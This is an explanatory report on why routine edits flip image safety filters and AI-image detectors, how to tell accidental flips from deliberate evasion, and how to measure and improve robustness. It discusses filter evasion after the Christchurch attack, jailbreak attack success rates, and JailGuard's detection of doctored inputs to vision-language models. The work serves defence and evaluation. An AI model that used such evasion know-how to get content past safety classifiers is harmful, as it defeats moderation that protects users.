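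*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, September 2026), the most recent large test, found that detectors mistook fakes for real pictures and real pictures for fakes. Its 1.43 million pictures include fakes from 42 generators, some as recent as Google's Nano Banana 2. The researchers based each fake on a description of a real picture, so that detectors could not tell real from fake by subject alone. They then applied chains of up to five changes drawn from 35 types. Many are ordinary, such as compression and colour changes, but some are deliberate attacks, so the results exaggerate the effect of normal use.

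On the hardest edited set, the best existing specialised detector had an AUC of 0.550, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on the new collection raised the best AUC to 0.752. The method behind DRCT-ConvB, the best detector in RRDataset, scored 0.535 without this training and 0.685 with it.

General-purpose VLMs also performed poorly. Across 18 model settings, the median AUC was 0.625 on the unedited pictures and 0.538 on the edited ones. The largest Gemma 4 model did best on the edited pictures, with an AUC of 0.622. This was higher than the best existing specialised detector's score but well below that of the best detector trained on the new collection.

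After the edits, the specialised detectors generally missed more fakes and flagged more real pictures. The VLM missed fewer fakes but flagged more real pictures for every group of edits. It answered "generated" more often, the reverse of the shift that recapture caused in DIRE, and became worse at telling real pictures from fakes. A platform that used such a model to label uploads could mark a real photograph of a bombed street as "AI-generated" because several people had forwarded it.

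## When the same edit is an accident and when it is evasion

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video over the next 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Facebook removed the other 300,000 or so, about one in five, after they had gone online.

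Facebook had hashed the original video of the New Zealand attack to block further copies, but many still got through. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019), a vice president at Facebook, says the company found more than 800 visually distinct variants and attributes them to two groups. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat the matching. A broader group made copies harder to match without meaning to. Some filmed a television or computer with a phone and sent the clip to a friend, and others recorded their own screens.

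Rosen does not say how many of the 300,000 copies came from each group, so the figure does not measure accidents or evasion separately. It does not give a flip rate either. Facebook added detection methods in response to the attack, so a copy that got through early might have been blocked later. One of those methods matched soundtracks, so it would not work on still images.

### What a count of variants can show

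Technology companies share hashes of such footage through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). In May 2022, a gunman inspired by the Christchurch attack killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast it on the streaming service Twitch. At most 28 people watched the broadcast, according to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022). In about 26 hours, GIFCT's members added about 870 visually distinct items from Buffalo to their shared database (740 images and 130 videos), counting copies that look the same or nearly the same to a person as one item.

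GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a debrief on the Buffalo attack, concludes from this number that there were "significant adversarial attempts" to produce variants. There may well have been, but the number doesn't show it. Rosen's account makes clear that people who film a screen also create variants. Most of the Buffalo items were images, and two frames from different moments of one video can look distinct even if nobody edited them. Some items may also have shown the attacker's manifesto, which GIFCT allowed members to add.

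The counts also vary enormously between attacks. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists eight alerts between December 2025 and September 2026 for footage or other material made by attackers. Members added about 6,681 items during the alert for an attack in Moscow Oblast in December, GIFCT reports, and about 45 after an attack in Italy in March. GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Schongau* gives a count of about four after an attack in Germany in July. All three alerts lasted between 23 and 33 hours. Evasion alone seems unlikely to explain a range from four to 6,681. The amount of material the attacker produced and the number of people who wanted to see it probably matter a lot too.

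### The reason for the edit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions people who re-film a television screen to stream a boxing match without the copyright filter recognising it. Rosen describes people who did the same to send a clip to a friend. The two recordings could be identical, pixel for pixel, and a filter would then have to classify them the same way. Gilmer and colleagues accordingly define an input as adversarial if an adversary supplied it, even if nothing about the input itself is unusual.

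An edit is evasion if the person chose it for its effect on the filter, and an accident if not. One test is whether they would have made the same edit if the platform had no filter. The person with the phone would have, because filming the television was the easiest way to share the clip, but the pirate would have streamed the clean picture.

A person's reason for editing a picture or video can differ from their reason for sharing it. Rosen notes that some people shared the Christchurch video to promote the killer's actions, some out of curiosity and some to condemn the violence. A supporter of the killer might film a laptop screen because that is the quickest way to copy the video, and if the copy gets past the filter, the failure is accidental. A campaigner who alters the video so that her condemnation of it stays online is evading the filter.

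An edit should count as deliberate evasion only if it also leaves the forbidden content in place. Someone who covers up the nudity in a photograph so that a filter will accept it has complied with the rule, and the filter is right to pass the new version.

### Four hard examples

A newspaper's picture editor crops a photograph of a street attack to fit a wide banner. The wounded man is still visible, but the filter no longer flags the picture. This is an accident, because the editor would have made the same crop if there were no filter. It would be evasion if the editor had tried different crops until the platform accepted one that still showed the wounds. It would still be evasion if the picture were newsworthy, although its news value might be a good reason for the platform to allow it. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook made no exception for news and banned even short segments of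 the video in news reports.

A charity blurs a victim's face before it publishes a photograph, and the blurred copy no longer matches a banned original. The mismatch is again an accident. But suppose the charity has noticed that blurred pictures get through more often, and it starts to blur parts of the background as well. It would have blurred the face anyway, so only the extra blur is evasion. A platform could hardly tell from the file alone which parts were blurred to protect the victim and which to get past the filter.

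A hateful meme that ten people post in turn is harder to classify. The first person alters it to get it past a filter. The other nine save and repost it, and each time an app shrinks and recompresses it. Their copies still carry the first person's edit, but those nine people did nothing to evade the filter. Similarly, many copies of the Christchurch video showed the same browser toolbar, which matched a recording that someone had posted on the message board 8chan. The people who passed those copies on had evidently not all made their own recordings.

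The last example is a user whose upload fails. She assumes the app has crashed, takes a screenshot of her photograph and posts that instead. If the filter correctly blocked the photograph but passes the screenshot, the failure is accidental, because she did not know a filter was involved. It would be evasion if the app had told her the picture broke the rules and she took the screenshot for that reason. A platform that shows only "something went wrong" will therefore find it harder to tell whether a second attempt is evasion.

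### Average case and worst case

People who make ordinary edits do not change their habits when a platform updates its filter, so the platform can sample their edits, measure the flip rate and expect it to hold for a while. People trying to evade the filter look for another edit when one stops working. Gilmer and colleagues argue more formally that any method of producing inputs that ignores the filter gives a stable distribution, which the defender can sample and train on, but a method that depends on the filter does not.

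The two problems therefore need different measurements:

Average flip rate = the sum, over all ordinary edits, of each edit's share of edited uploads × its flip rate

Worst-case flip rate = flagged pictures that at least one permitted edit flips ÷ all flagged pictures

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) draws the same distinction for a single input. Its average-case measure is the probability that a classifier's label stays the same when random noise changes the input. An input fails the worst-case test if that probability is below 1. An image whose label stays the same under 999 of 1,000 equally likely changes therefore scores 99.9% on the average-case measure but fails the worst-case test.

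Classifiers with the same average flip rate can have different worst-case rates, meaning the share of pictures that at least one edit flips. Suppose a tester applies five edits to 100 flagged pictures, and each edit flips four of them. The average flip rate is 4%, however common each edit is. If the same four pictures flip every time, the worst-case rate is also 4%. If each edit flips a different four, it is 20%. Borderline pictures tend to flip under many edits, so a classifier's worst-case rate will often be somewhere in between. The tester needs the results for each picture to calculate it, because each edit's flip rate is 4% in both cases.

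A worst-case test must also limit the edits it permits, since painting the whole picture black would flip almost any verdict. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a suitable limit for this kind of problem, which allows obvious edits as long as they preserve the content. The number of flips the test finds is still only a minimum, because an edit that nobody tested might flip more pictures. An evader can also leave the picture unedited and hope the filter wrongly passes it, which would not count as a flip.

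Some measures fall between the average case and the worst case. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training for the average case leaves models brittle, while training for the worst case can make them too conservative. They propose training models to withstand most changes rather than all, and they tested this on small pictures of digits and everyday objects. A similar measure for a safety filter would be the share of flagged pictures that stay flagged under at least 95% of ordinary edits. This would show whether an average flip rate of 4% comes from a small risk to every picture or from a few pictures that nearly always flip.

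How much weight to give each measure depends on how common evasion is. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, writes that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a model trained to resist attacks was better than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies only to those models and that kind of attack, but an operator could calculate one for any two filters.

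### What an "attack success rate" measures

Published attack success rates often mix average-case and worst-case results. In their audit of commercial services, Alecci and colleagues calculate both with the same formula and report them under the same name. The greyscale rate comes from one fixed edit, so it is a reasonable estimate of how often people who convert pictures to greyscale would get past a filter by accident. For edits with adjustable strength, the researchers limit how different the altered picture may look and test the strongest version within that limit. People don't choose ordinary edits that way, so the resulting rate is a poor estimate of how often accidents happen.

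The second rate also falls short of a true worst case, because it uses the strongest permitted version of each alteration, and a verdict can change at a mild strength and change back at a stronger one. An appendix comes closer by counting the pictures whose verdict changed at least once across all the strengths tested, which gives much higher figures. But it sets no limit on how different the picture may look, so some of those changes may involve badly degraded pictures. To compare types of content, the audit also averages the rates over all its alterations, which gives each one equal weight even though some would hardly ever occur in real traffic.

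The problem is common in tests of chatbots too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for one way of getting a language model to answer harmful requests and 31% for another. For the first figure, a request in effect counted as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful. The second figure was based on one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

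The number of attempts alone can produce a huge difference. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%. The formula is more relevant to chatbots, whose answers vary between runs, than to safety classifiers, whose scores hardly vary. Testers should therefore report how many attempts each picture had and whether one success was enough.

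### One million unsafe uploads

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 unsafe pictures to a platform, and its filter would flag every one of them unedited. Ordinary edits have altered 30% of the pictures, the average flip rate from unsafe to safe is 4%, and nobody is trying to evade the filter. Then

1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 12,000

The filter misses 12,000 unsafe pictures that it would have caught without the edits. The 4% flip rate is an assumption, though it is close to OpenAI's greyscale flip rate for pornography in the commercial audit. At 16%, near the audit's rate for UnsafeBench, the filter would miss 48,000.

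The mix of edits matters as much as the rate for each one. The 4% could come from 200,000 lightly edited pictures with a flip rate of 1% and 100,000 heavily edited ones with a rate of 10%, which give 2,000 and 10,000 misses. A laboratory test with equal numbers of light and heavy edits would give a flip rate of 5.5%. Applied to the same 300,000 pictures, that rate would mean 16,500 misses, over a third more than the actual 12,000.

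No real filter flags every unsafe original. If this one missed 10% of them, it would miss 100,000 pictures even without edits, and the edits would add 10,800 more (900,000 × 0.30 × 0.04). Edits would also cause the filter to flag some pictures it had originally missed. If that happened to 5% of the 30,000 missed pictures that were edited, the filter would catch 1,500, and the net increase in misses would be 9,300.

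The same calculation works for false alarms. Suppose the platform also receives 99,000,000 harmless uploads, all of which the filter would pass unedited. Ordinary edits have again altered 30% of them, and one edited picture in 1,000 flips from safe to unsafe:

99,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 29,700

The edits cause almost two and a half times as many false alarms as misses, even though the flip rate is 40 times lower for harmless pictures. The platform would need a rate of about one in 2,500 to keep new false alarms to 12,000. A test with 1,000 harmless pictures could not distinguish that rate from the current one, since either would typically produce one flip or none.

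Evasion could add fewer misses than accidents do. If people trying to evade the filter made 2,000 more unsafe uploads, and half of those uploads got through, they would add 1,000 misses to the 12,000 accidental ones. Evaders would need 24,000 such uploads to match the accidents. But counting misses understates the harm evaders can do, because they choose which pictures to get through and may work together to spread them. The number of evaders is hard to estimate. Facebook's two statements on Christchurch don't include an estimate, even though the company knew of a group working to defeat its matching.

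### Inferring intent from behaviour

The same file can result from an accident or from evasion, so platforms have to look for signs of intent in what the user does. The clearest sign is probably repeated uploads of altered copies of a picture after it was blocked, especially if the user knew why it was blocked. Several accounts that upload new variants of one banned picture at about the same time may be coordinating, as the core group did after Christchurch. An edit that makes the picture look worse for no obvious reason is also suspicious, though people do add odd effects for fun.

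A single retry is weak evidence of evasion. Suppose a platform blocks pictures from 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 want to evade the filter. Within an hour, 800 of the evaders (80%) upload an altered copy, and so do 4,950 of the other 99,000 users (5%), who think the upload failed or the block was a mistake. Only about one in seven of the users who retry is therefore an evader. Suppose half of those 800 evaders and 2% of those 4,950 others go on to upload a third altered copy. If the platform waits for the third copy before suspending anyone, it suspends 400 evaders and 99 others, so about one in five suspensions is still a mistake. These rates are invented, and a platform would have to measure its own.

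People whose pictures should never have been blocked are especially easy to mistake for evaders. Meta's reviewers added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned pictures, and its software then removed copies across the platform. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the cartoon broke no rule. Of the 215 users who appealed the removals, 98% won. A user who had trimmed the cartoon and reposted it after the block would have looked like an evader. By the no-filter test, they would have chosen the edit for its effect on the filter. But allowing the trimmed copy would have been the right decision, because the cartoon was not forbidden.

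The Board recommended that Meta publish error rates for pictures it had wrongly added to its bank and limit how long they stay there once someone has flagged them for review. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a tool that looks for patterns in appeals to find the causes of false alarms. The tool should help with pictures that many people share, but a private photograph that only one person posts will not produce a pattern.

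A platform can reduce the damage from such mistakes by deciding separately about the picture and the account. It can remove a banned picture whatever the user's reason for editing it. A suspension should require evidence about the user, and a reviewer should first check that the original block was correct. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a site might ban someone the first time they upload a pornographic picture, which would leave an evader few chances to test the filter. The same rule would also ban a user if the filter flagged their harmless photograph after an app compressed it.

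## What makes filters steadier, and what it costs

Careful suspension rules limit the harm when an ordinary edit flips a filter's verdict, but they don't prevent the flip. To prevent it, developers can try to make the filter itself steadier by changing how they train it or by adding checks and corrections when it runs. Most of the recent evidence for these methods comes from AI-image detectors and general-purpose VLMs, so it may not fully apply to nudity or violence filters.

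### Training on edited copies

The obvious remedy is to add edited copies to the training pictures, with the same labels as the originals. But this can make a network worse at its main task. In 2016, Zheng and colleagues tried it with random noise on a network that ranks pictures by similarity. Its score fell from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with stronger noise.

Their alternative was stability training, which uses the altered copy only to check that the two outputs agree:

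L = L₀(x) + α × D(f(x), f(x′))

Here x is the original picture and x′ is its altered copy. The task loss L₀ measures how wrong the network's answer on the original is. D is the distance between the network's outputs for the two pictures, and α sets how much that distance counts. Training adjusts the network to minimize L.

Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.50 scores an unsafe photograph at 0.60 and a compressed copy at 0.45. The task loss raises the original's score, and the penalty brings the copy's score closer to it. If the filter instead scores both at 0.10, it misses both, but the penalty is zero, so only the task loss can correct the error.

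The altered copies would roughly double the computation in each training step. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by training the network normally first and then applying the penalty only to its last layers.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with LoRA-based Pairwise Training*, trained an AI-image detector with a loss closely based on this one. They added a second penalty on differences between the network's features for the two pictures. With ordinary training on clean and edited pictures, the detector had an AUC of 87.91% on a public test set of both kinds. The output penalty alone raised this to 88.06%, and both penalties raised it to 89.26%.

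That gain is modest, and some of it may be chance because the test used only 2,500 pictures. Extra training data added about three points, and replacing CLIP with a larger pretrained model added another two and a half to three. A developer with a limited budget should probably start with those two changes.

Robust training doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean pictures by much. On an older test collection, Xia and colleagues' detector was 96.0% accurate on clean pictures and 90.4% accurate after JPEG compression. Another detector, Effort, was 97.2% accurate on clean pictures but only 60.3% accurate after compression. The two detectors differ in more than their training, so the gap after compression can't be attributed to the loss function alone.

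### Do the gains reach other edits?

Zheng and colleagues wrote that making a network robust to one class of edits does not make it robust to others, so they trained on general random noise instead of particular edits. Yet in their own results, some robustness did carry over. The network trained with noise became better at recognising near-duplicates after JPEG compression, shrinking and slight cropping, none of which it had trained on. The crops removed only a few pixels, so the result may not hold for a crop that removes half the scene.

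*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested detectors on pictures altered by chains of one to five edits, drawn from 36 types. Each stage used a different set of edits to keep teams from tuning their detectors to particular ones. The best teams reached AUCs above 97% on the edited pictures. But the final private test had only two types of edit that the public test lacked, and Xia and colleagues had chosen some of their training edits after inspecting earlier test pictures. The high scores therefore show that detectors can withstand edits their developers anticipated, but they give much less evidence about unanticipated edits.

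Other work suggests that training on edited pictures is not enough by itself, and that what a detector looks for also matters. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) retrained three older detectors of altered faces on the same edited pictures as its own detector. The older detectors' performance still fell sharply under heavy compression and blur, while the new detector's stayed steadier.

In *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts*, Li and colleagues tried to make a detector ignore compression. They gave it the extra task of telling whether a picture had been compressed, then reversed the training signal from that task so that the detector learned features that don't reveal compression. With varying levels of compression, it averaged 77.4% accuracy across 17 test sets, compared with 72.1% for the next best detector. It still misjudged more than one picture in five, and the test covered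 no edits other than compression.

### What can go wrong in training

A filter trained on edited pictures can learn to sort pictures by their edits rather than their content. Mismatched file formats can cause the same problem in AI-image detectors. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that a detector trained on compressed pictures learned to treat compression damage as a sign of one class. A violence filter could make the same error if its unsafe examples came from forwarded chat messages and its safe ones from a stock photo library. Developers can prevent this by applying the same mix of edits to safe and unsafe pictures.

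Xia and colleagues found that making the training edits more severe helped up to a point and then hurt, partly because the training pictures no longer resembled the test pictures.

Cropping needs particular care because it can make an unsafe picture safe. If a random crop removes the gun from a photograph, a stability penalty would still train the filter to give the original and the copy the same verdict. A developer should check that each training edit leaves the unsafe content in place. Including pairs whose verdicts should differ also helps. Helbling and colleagues report that adding their pairs, in which only the unsafe detail changes, helped small guard models learn from fewer examples.

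### Checking several versions of one picture

An operator who cannot retrain a filter can make several slightly altered versions of each upload, run the filter on all of them and combine the results. Suppose the filter flags any score above 0.50, and five versions of an unsafe picture score 0.48, 0.55, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.53. Two of the versions would pass on their own, but a majority vote flags the picture.

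Another rule is to take the highest score, which flags a picture if any version crosses the threshold. This catches more unsafe pictures but also raises false alarms. A harmless picture whose versions score 0.30, 0.35, 0.28, 0.52 and 0.33 would pass a vote and fail this rule. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pictures and its errors on the five versions are independent, the rate rises to

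1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ = 0.5%

For 99 million harmless uploads, that means about 494,000 false alarms instead of 99,000. The real increase would be smaller, because versions of one picture tend to get similar scores. This also reduces the benefit, since a filter that misses one version will often miss the others. The operator could raise the threshold to remove the extra false alarms, but would also lose some of the extra catches.

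Combining scores cannot restore what an earlier edit removed. If an upload is a tiny screenshot with an illegible caption, the caption will be illegible in all five versions.

In the NTIRE competition, the team from Ant International scored several altered versions of each picture with two models of seven billion parameters each. The system processed 2.21 pictures a second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would need more than 500 of those chips. Much of the computation comes from the size of the models, not from the extra versions.

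It is also unclear how much the extra versions helped. The winning team, MICV, averaged the outputs of several networks but does not describe using altered versions when checking pictures. Its AUC on edited pictures was almost the same as Ant's (97.2% for both teams on the private test). MICV trained its detector in about eight hours on 32 A100s, or roughly 256 chip-hours. Ant's system would use that much chip time to check about two million pictures.

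### Treating disagreement as a warning

In *JAILGUARD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated disagreement between the answers to different versions of an input as evidence of an attack. They reasoned that a doctored input depends on delicate details, so small changes should break the attack and change the answers, while answers to a normal input should hardly change.

JailGuard makes eight altered copies of an input and gets the model's answer to each. It converts the answers into lists of numbers and flags the input if any two lists differ by more than a set amount. It also flags the input if the model refuses all eight copies.

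The researchers tested pictures on MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, with 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. A policy that combined three kinds of alteration classified 82.9% of the inputs correctly, compared with 70.7% for the best existing defence. It caught 353 of the attacks (88%). The published precision implies that it also flagged about 124 of the harmless inputs (21%).

That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary traffic. If 1,000 of 100,000 inputs were attacks, JailGuard would catch about 880 of them and flag roughly 20,500 harmless inputs, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. The 82.9% is probably a little too high, because the researchers used 70% of the data to choose the threshold and the mix of alterations, then reported results on the whole set. Using eight copies also requires eight times as many model calls, though the researchers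 found that accuracy held up fairly well with four.

Disagreement between copies is an even poorer sign of tampering for a safety classifier. An unedited holiday photograph that scores 0.51 may drop to 0.49 when the operator brightens it slightly, so its copies will get different verdicts even though nobody has tampered with it. A blatantly violent photograph may score above 0.90 in every version and show no disagreement. The method therefore finds borderline pictures as well as doctored ones. An operator could reasonably send such pictures to a human reviewer, but should not treat them as evidence against the uploader.

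### Correcting the model while it answers

A VLM writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and a slight change in the picture can alter an early word and lead to a different conclusion. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLIPDIR, a method meant to prevent this without retraining the model.

FLIPDIR must be prepared separately for each combination of model, type of question and type of edit. The researchers collect pairs of original and edited pictures that got different answers, and record the model's internal activity just before it starts each answer. For each pair, they subtract one recording from the other, then find the eight directions that account for most of the differences.

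When the model later answers a question about a new picture, FLIPDIR measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next words. If the gap falls below 0.3, it weakens the part of the model's activity that lies along the eight directions and recalculates the next word. It continues these corrections until the gap exceeds 0.7. A gap below 0.3 is a sensible trigger because 93% of the words at which answers diverged had one, compared with 12% of other words.

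The researchers also built a test, VISFLIP, from questions on physics, robot scenes and medical pictures, with mild edits such as exposure changes and repeated compression. It measures how often a method restores the original answer after an edit flips it, and how often it leaves other answers unchanged. FLIPDIR had the best combined score in all 18 settings, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.8 points. It added about 8% to the computation needed to generate answers.

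FLIPDIR can get a high combined score without making a model steadier overall, because it also changes some answers that the edit had left alone. If flips are rare, the edit leaves the answers for most pictures alone, so these new changes can outnumber the answers FLIPDIR restores. The last column of the table gives the flip rate at which the two numbers would be equal, calculated from the published results.

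| Model, edit and questions | Flipped answers restored | Unflipped answers changed, edited pictures | Answers changed, unedited pictures | Flip rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, smudged lens, robot scenes | 66.3% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, recompression, physics | 66.3% | 12.9% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, recompression, physics | 51.7% | 29.1% | 29.4% | 36.0% |

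The first row has the lowest break-even rate of all 18 settings. If recompression flipped 4% of 1,000 answers in the second setting, FLIPDIR would restore about 27 of the 40 flipped answers but also change about 124 of the 960 that had not flipped. A safety verdict is simpler than a physics answer and might change less often, but there is no known test of FLIPDIR on safety verdicts.

The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which rules out commercial services, and the filter's owner has to know which edit to prepare for. VISFLIP counts an answer as restored if it matches the original answer, even if the original was wrong.

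The study's flip rates for larger models are a useful warning. On the physics questions, at least one of 15 copies with slightly changed exposure flipped GPT-5.5's answer 9.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8's 21.7% of the time. The average rate for a single copy could be far lower. Some of the flips may also be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers repeated one complete setting with an open model and got identical output all 1,040 times, but they report no such check for the two commercial models.

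AI-image detectors can also adjust themselves during use. *DEDCA* (2026) describes one whose accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 points after five kinds of ordinary edit, compared with 6.6 points without the adjustment. But if such adjustments carry over from one picture to the next, the same upload could get different verdicts on different days, which would make appeals harder to decide.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

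All these remedies reward a filter for giving the same answer twice. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, show that such consistency can be misleading in medicine. They asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, rephrased each question in several ways, and then asked it again without the X-ray. They labelled a sample "dangerous" if the model's answer stayed the same across all phrasings and without the X-ray.

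The model LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of only 1.5% on one collection, but 98.5% of its samples were dangerous. It was 82.6% accurate, but always answering "yes" would have been correct for 81% of the questions.

The flips in this study came from rephrased questions, not edited pictures, so the 1.5% doesn't measure how the model handles compression or cropping. The label "dangerous" is also a little harsh, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because a model may use the X-ray and become more confident in the same answer it would have given without the image.

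The more worrying result came when the researchers trained another model, MedGemma, with a penalty on differences between its answers to the original and rephrased questions, much like the penalty in stability training. On a balanced set of 98 questions, the flip rate fell from 42.9% to 4.1%, but the dangerous share rose from 25.5% to 78.6%.

Part of this rise is automatic, because only consistent answers can count as dangerous, and training made more answers consistent. This also partly explains the strong negative correlation (−0.89) that the researchers report between flip rates and dangerous shares. But the dangerous share also rose among MedGemma's consistent answers alone, from 45% to 82%. With the same kind of training, this share fell for LLaVA-Rad on both collections. A consistency penalty can evidently make a model rely less on the picture, but it doesn't always.

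A safety filter would fail in the same way if it passed nearly everything, or if it judged by the user's words and ignored the photograph. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend running each question again without the picture. A classifier that takes only pictures can't be tested this way, so its owner should use pairs like those in *SafetyPairs*, where the verdict should change from one picture to the other.

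### A test that a filter's owner can run

The test should use edits that occur in the owner's traffic. The owner can record the sizes, compression levels and screenshot shapes of a sample of uploads, then apply the same changes to test pictures in the same proportions. The owner can check the simulated edits by sending test pictures through popular apps and downloading them again. If the owner also trains the filter on edited copies, some types of edit should stay out of training, so that the test can measure whether the filter also improves on edits it wasn't trained on.

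Sending every unedited picture twice provides the control for flips that happen without an edit.

The owner should count flips in both directions, which takes thousands of pictures. Measuring a 4% flip rate from unsafe to safe to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 flagged pictures. Flips from safe to unsafe are usually rarer. Even if none of 3,000 harmless pictures flipped, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, which would mean tens of thousands of false alarms on a large platform.

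Results by category matter because a low average can hide a weak spot, as OpenAI's greyscale results did for pornography and the broader UnsafeBench collection. Small categories give rough figures. If 12 of 300 flagged self-harm pictures flip, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 7%.

Finally, people need to confirm that the unsafe content is still visible in the edited copies. Suppose the owner edits 1,500 pictures that were correctly flagged as unsafe, and 75 of the edited copies pass. Reviewers find that 15 of the 75 no longer show anything unsafe, so the filter was right to pass them. In the control, six of the 1,500 originals passed on the second try. That leaves about 54 failures caused by the edits, or 3.6%, instead of the 5% from counting all 75.

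Reviewers should judge each copy without knowing the filter's verdict. They can concentrate on the flipped pictures and a sample of the rest, which also limits how much disturbing material they see. The labelling could follow *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), in which two people independently labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, with an agreement score of 0.79 out of 1, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

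Another classifier would be cheaper but too inaccurate for this job. In the same study, OpenAI's moderation service agreed with the human labels on 89.2% of the pictures, and two other classifiers agreed on 73.5% and 59.0%. Even the best of them was wrong on about one picture in nine, which is too often to settle whether a filter's flip rate is 3% or 5%.
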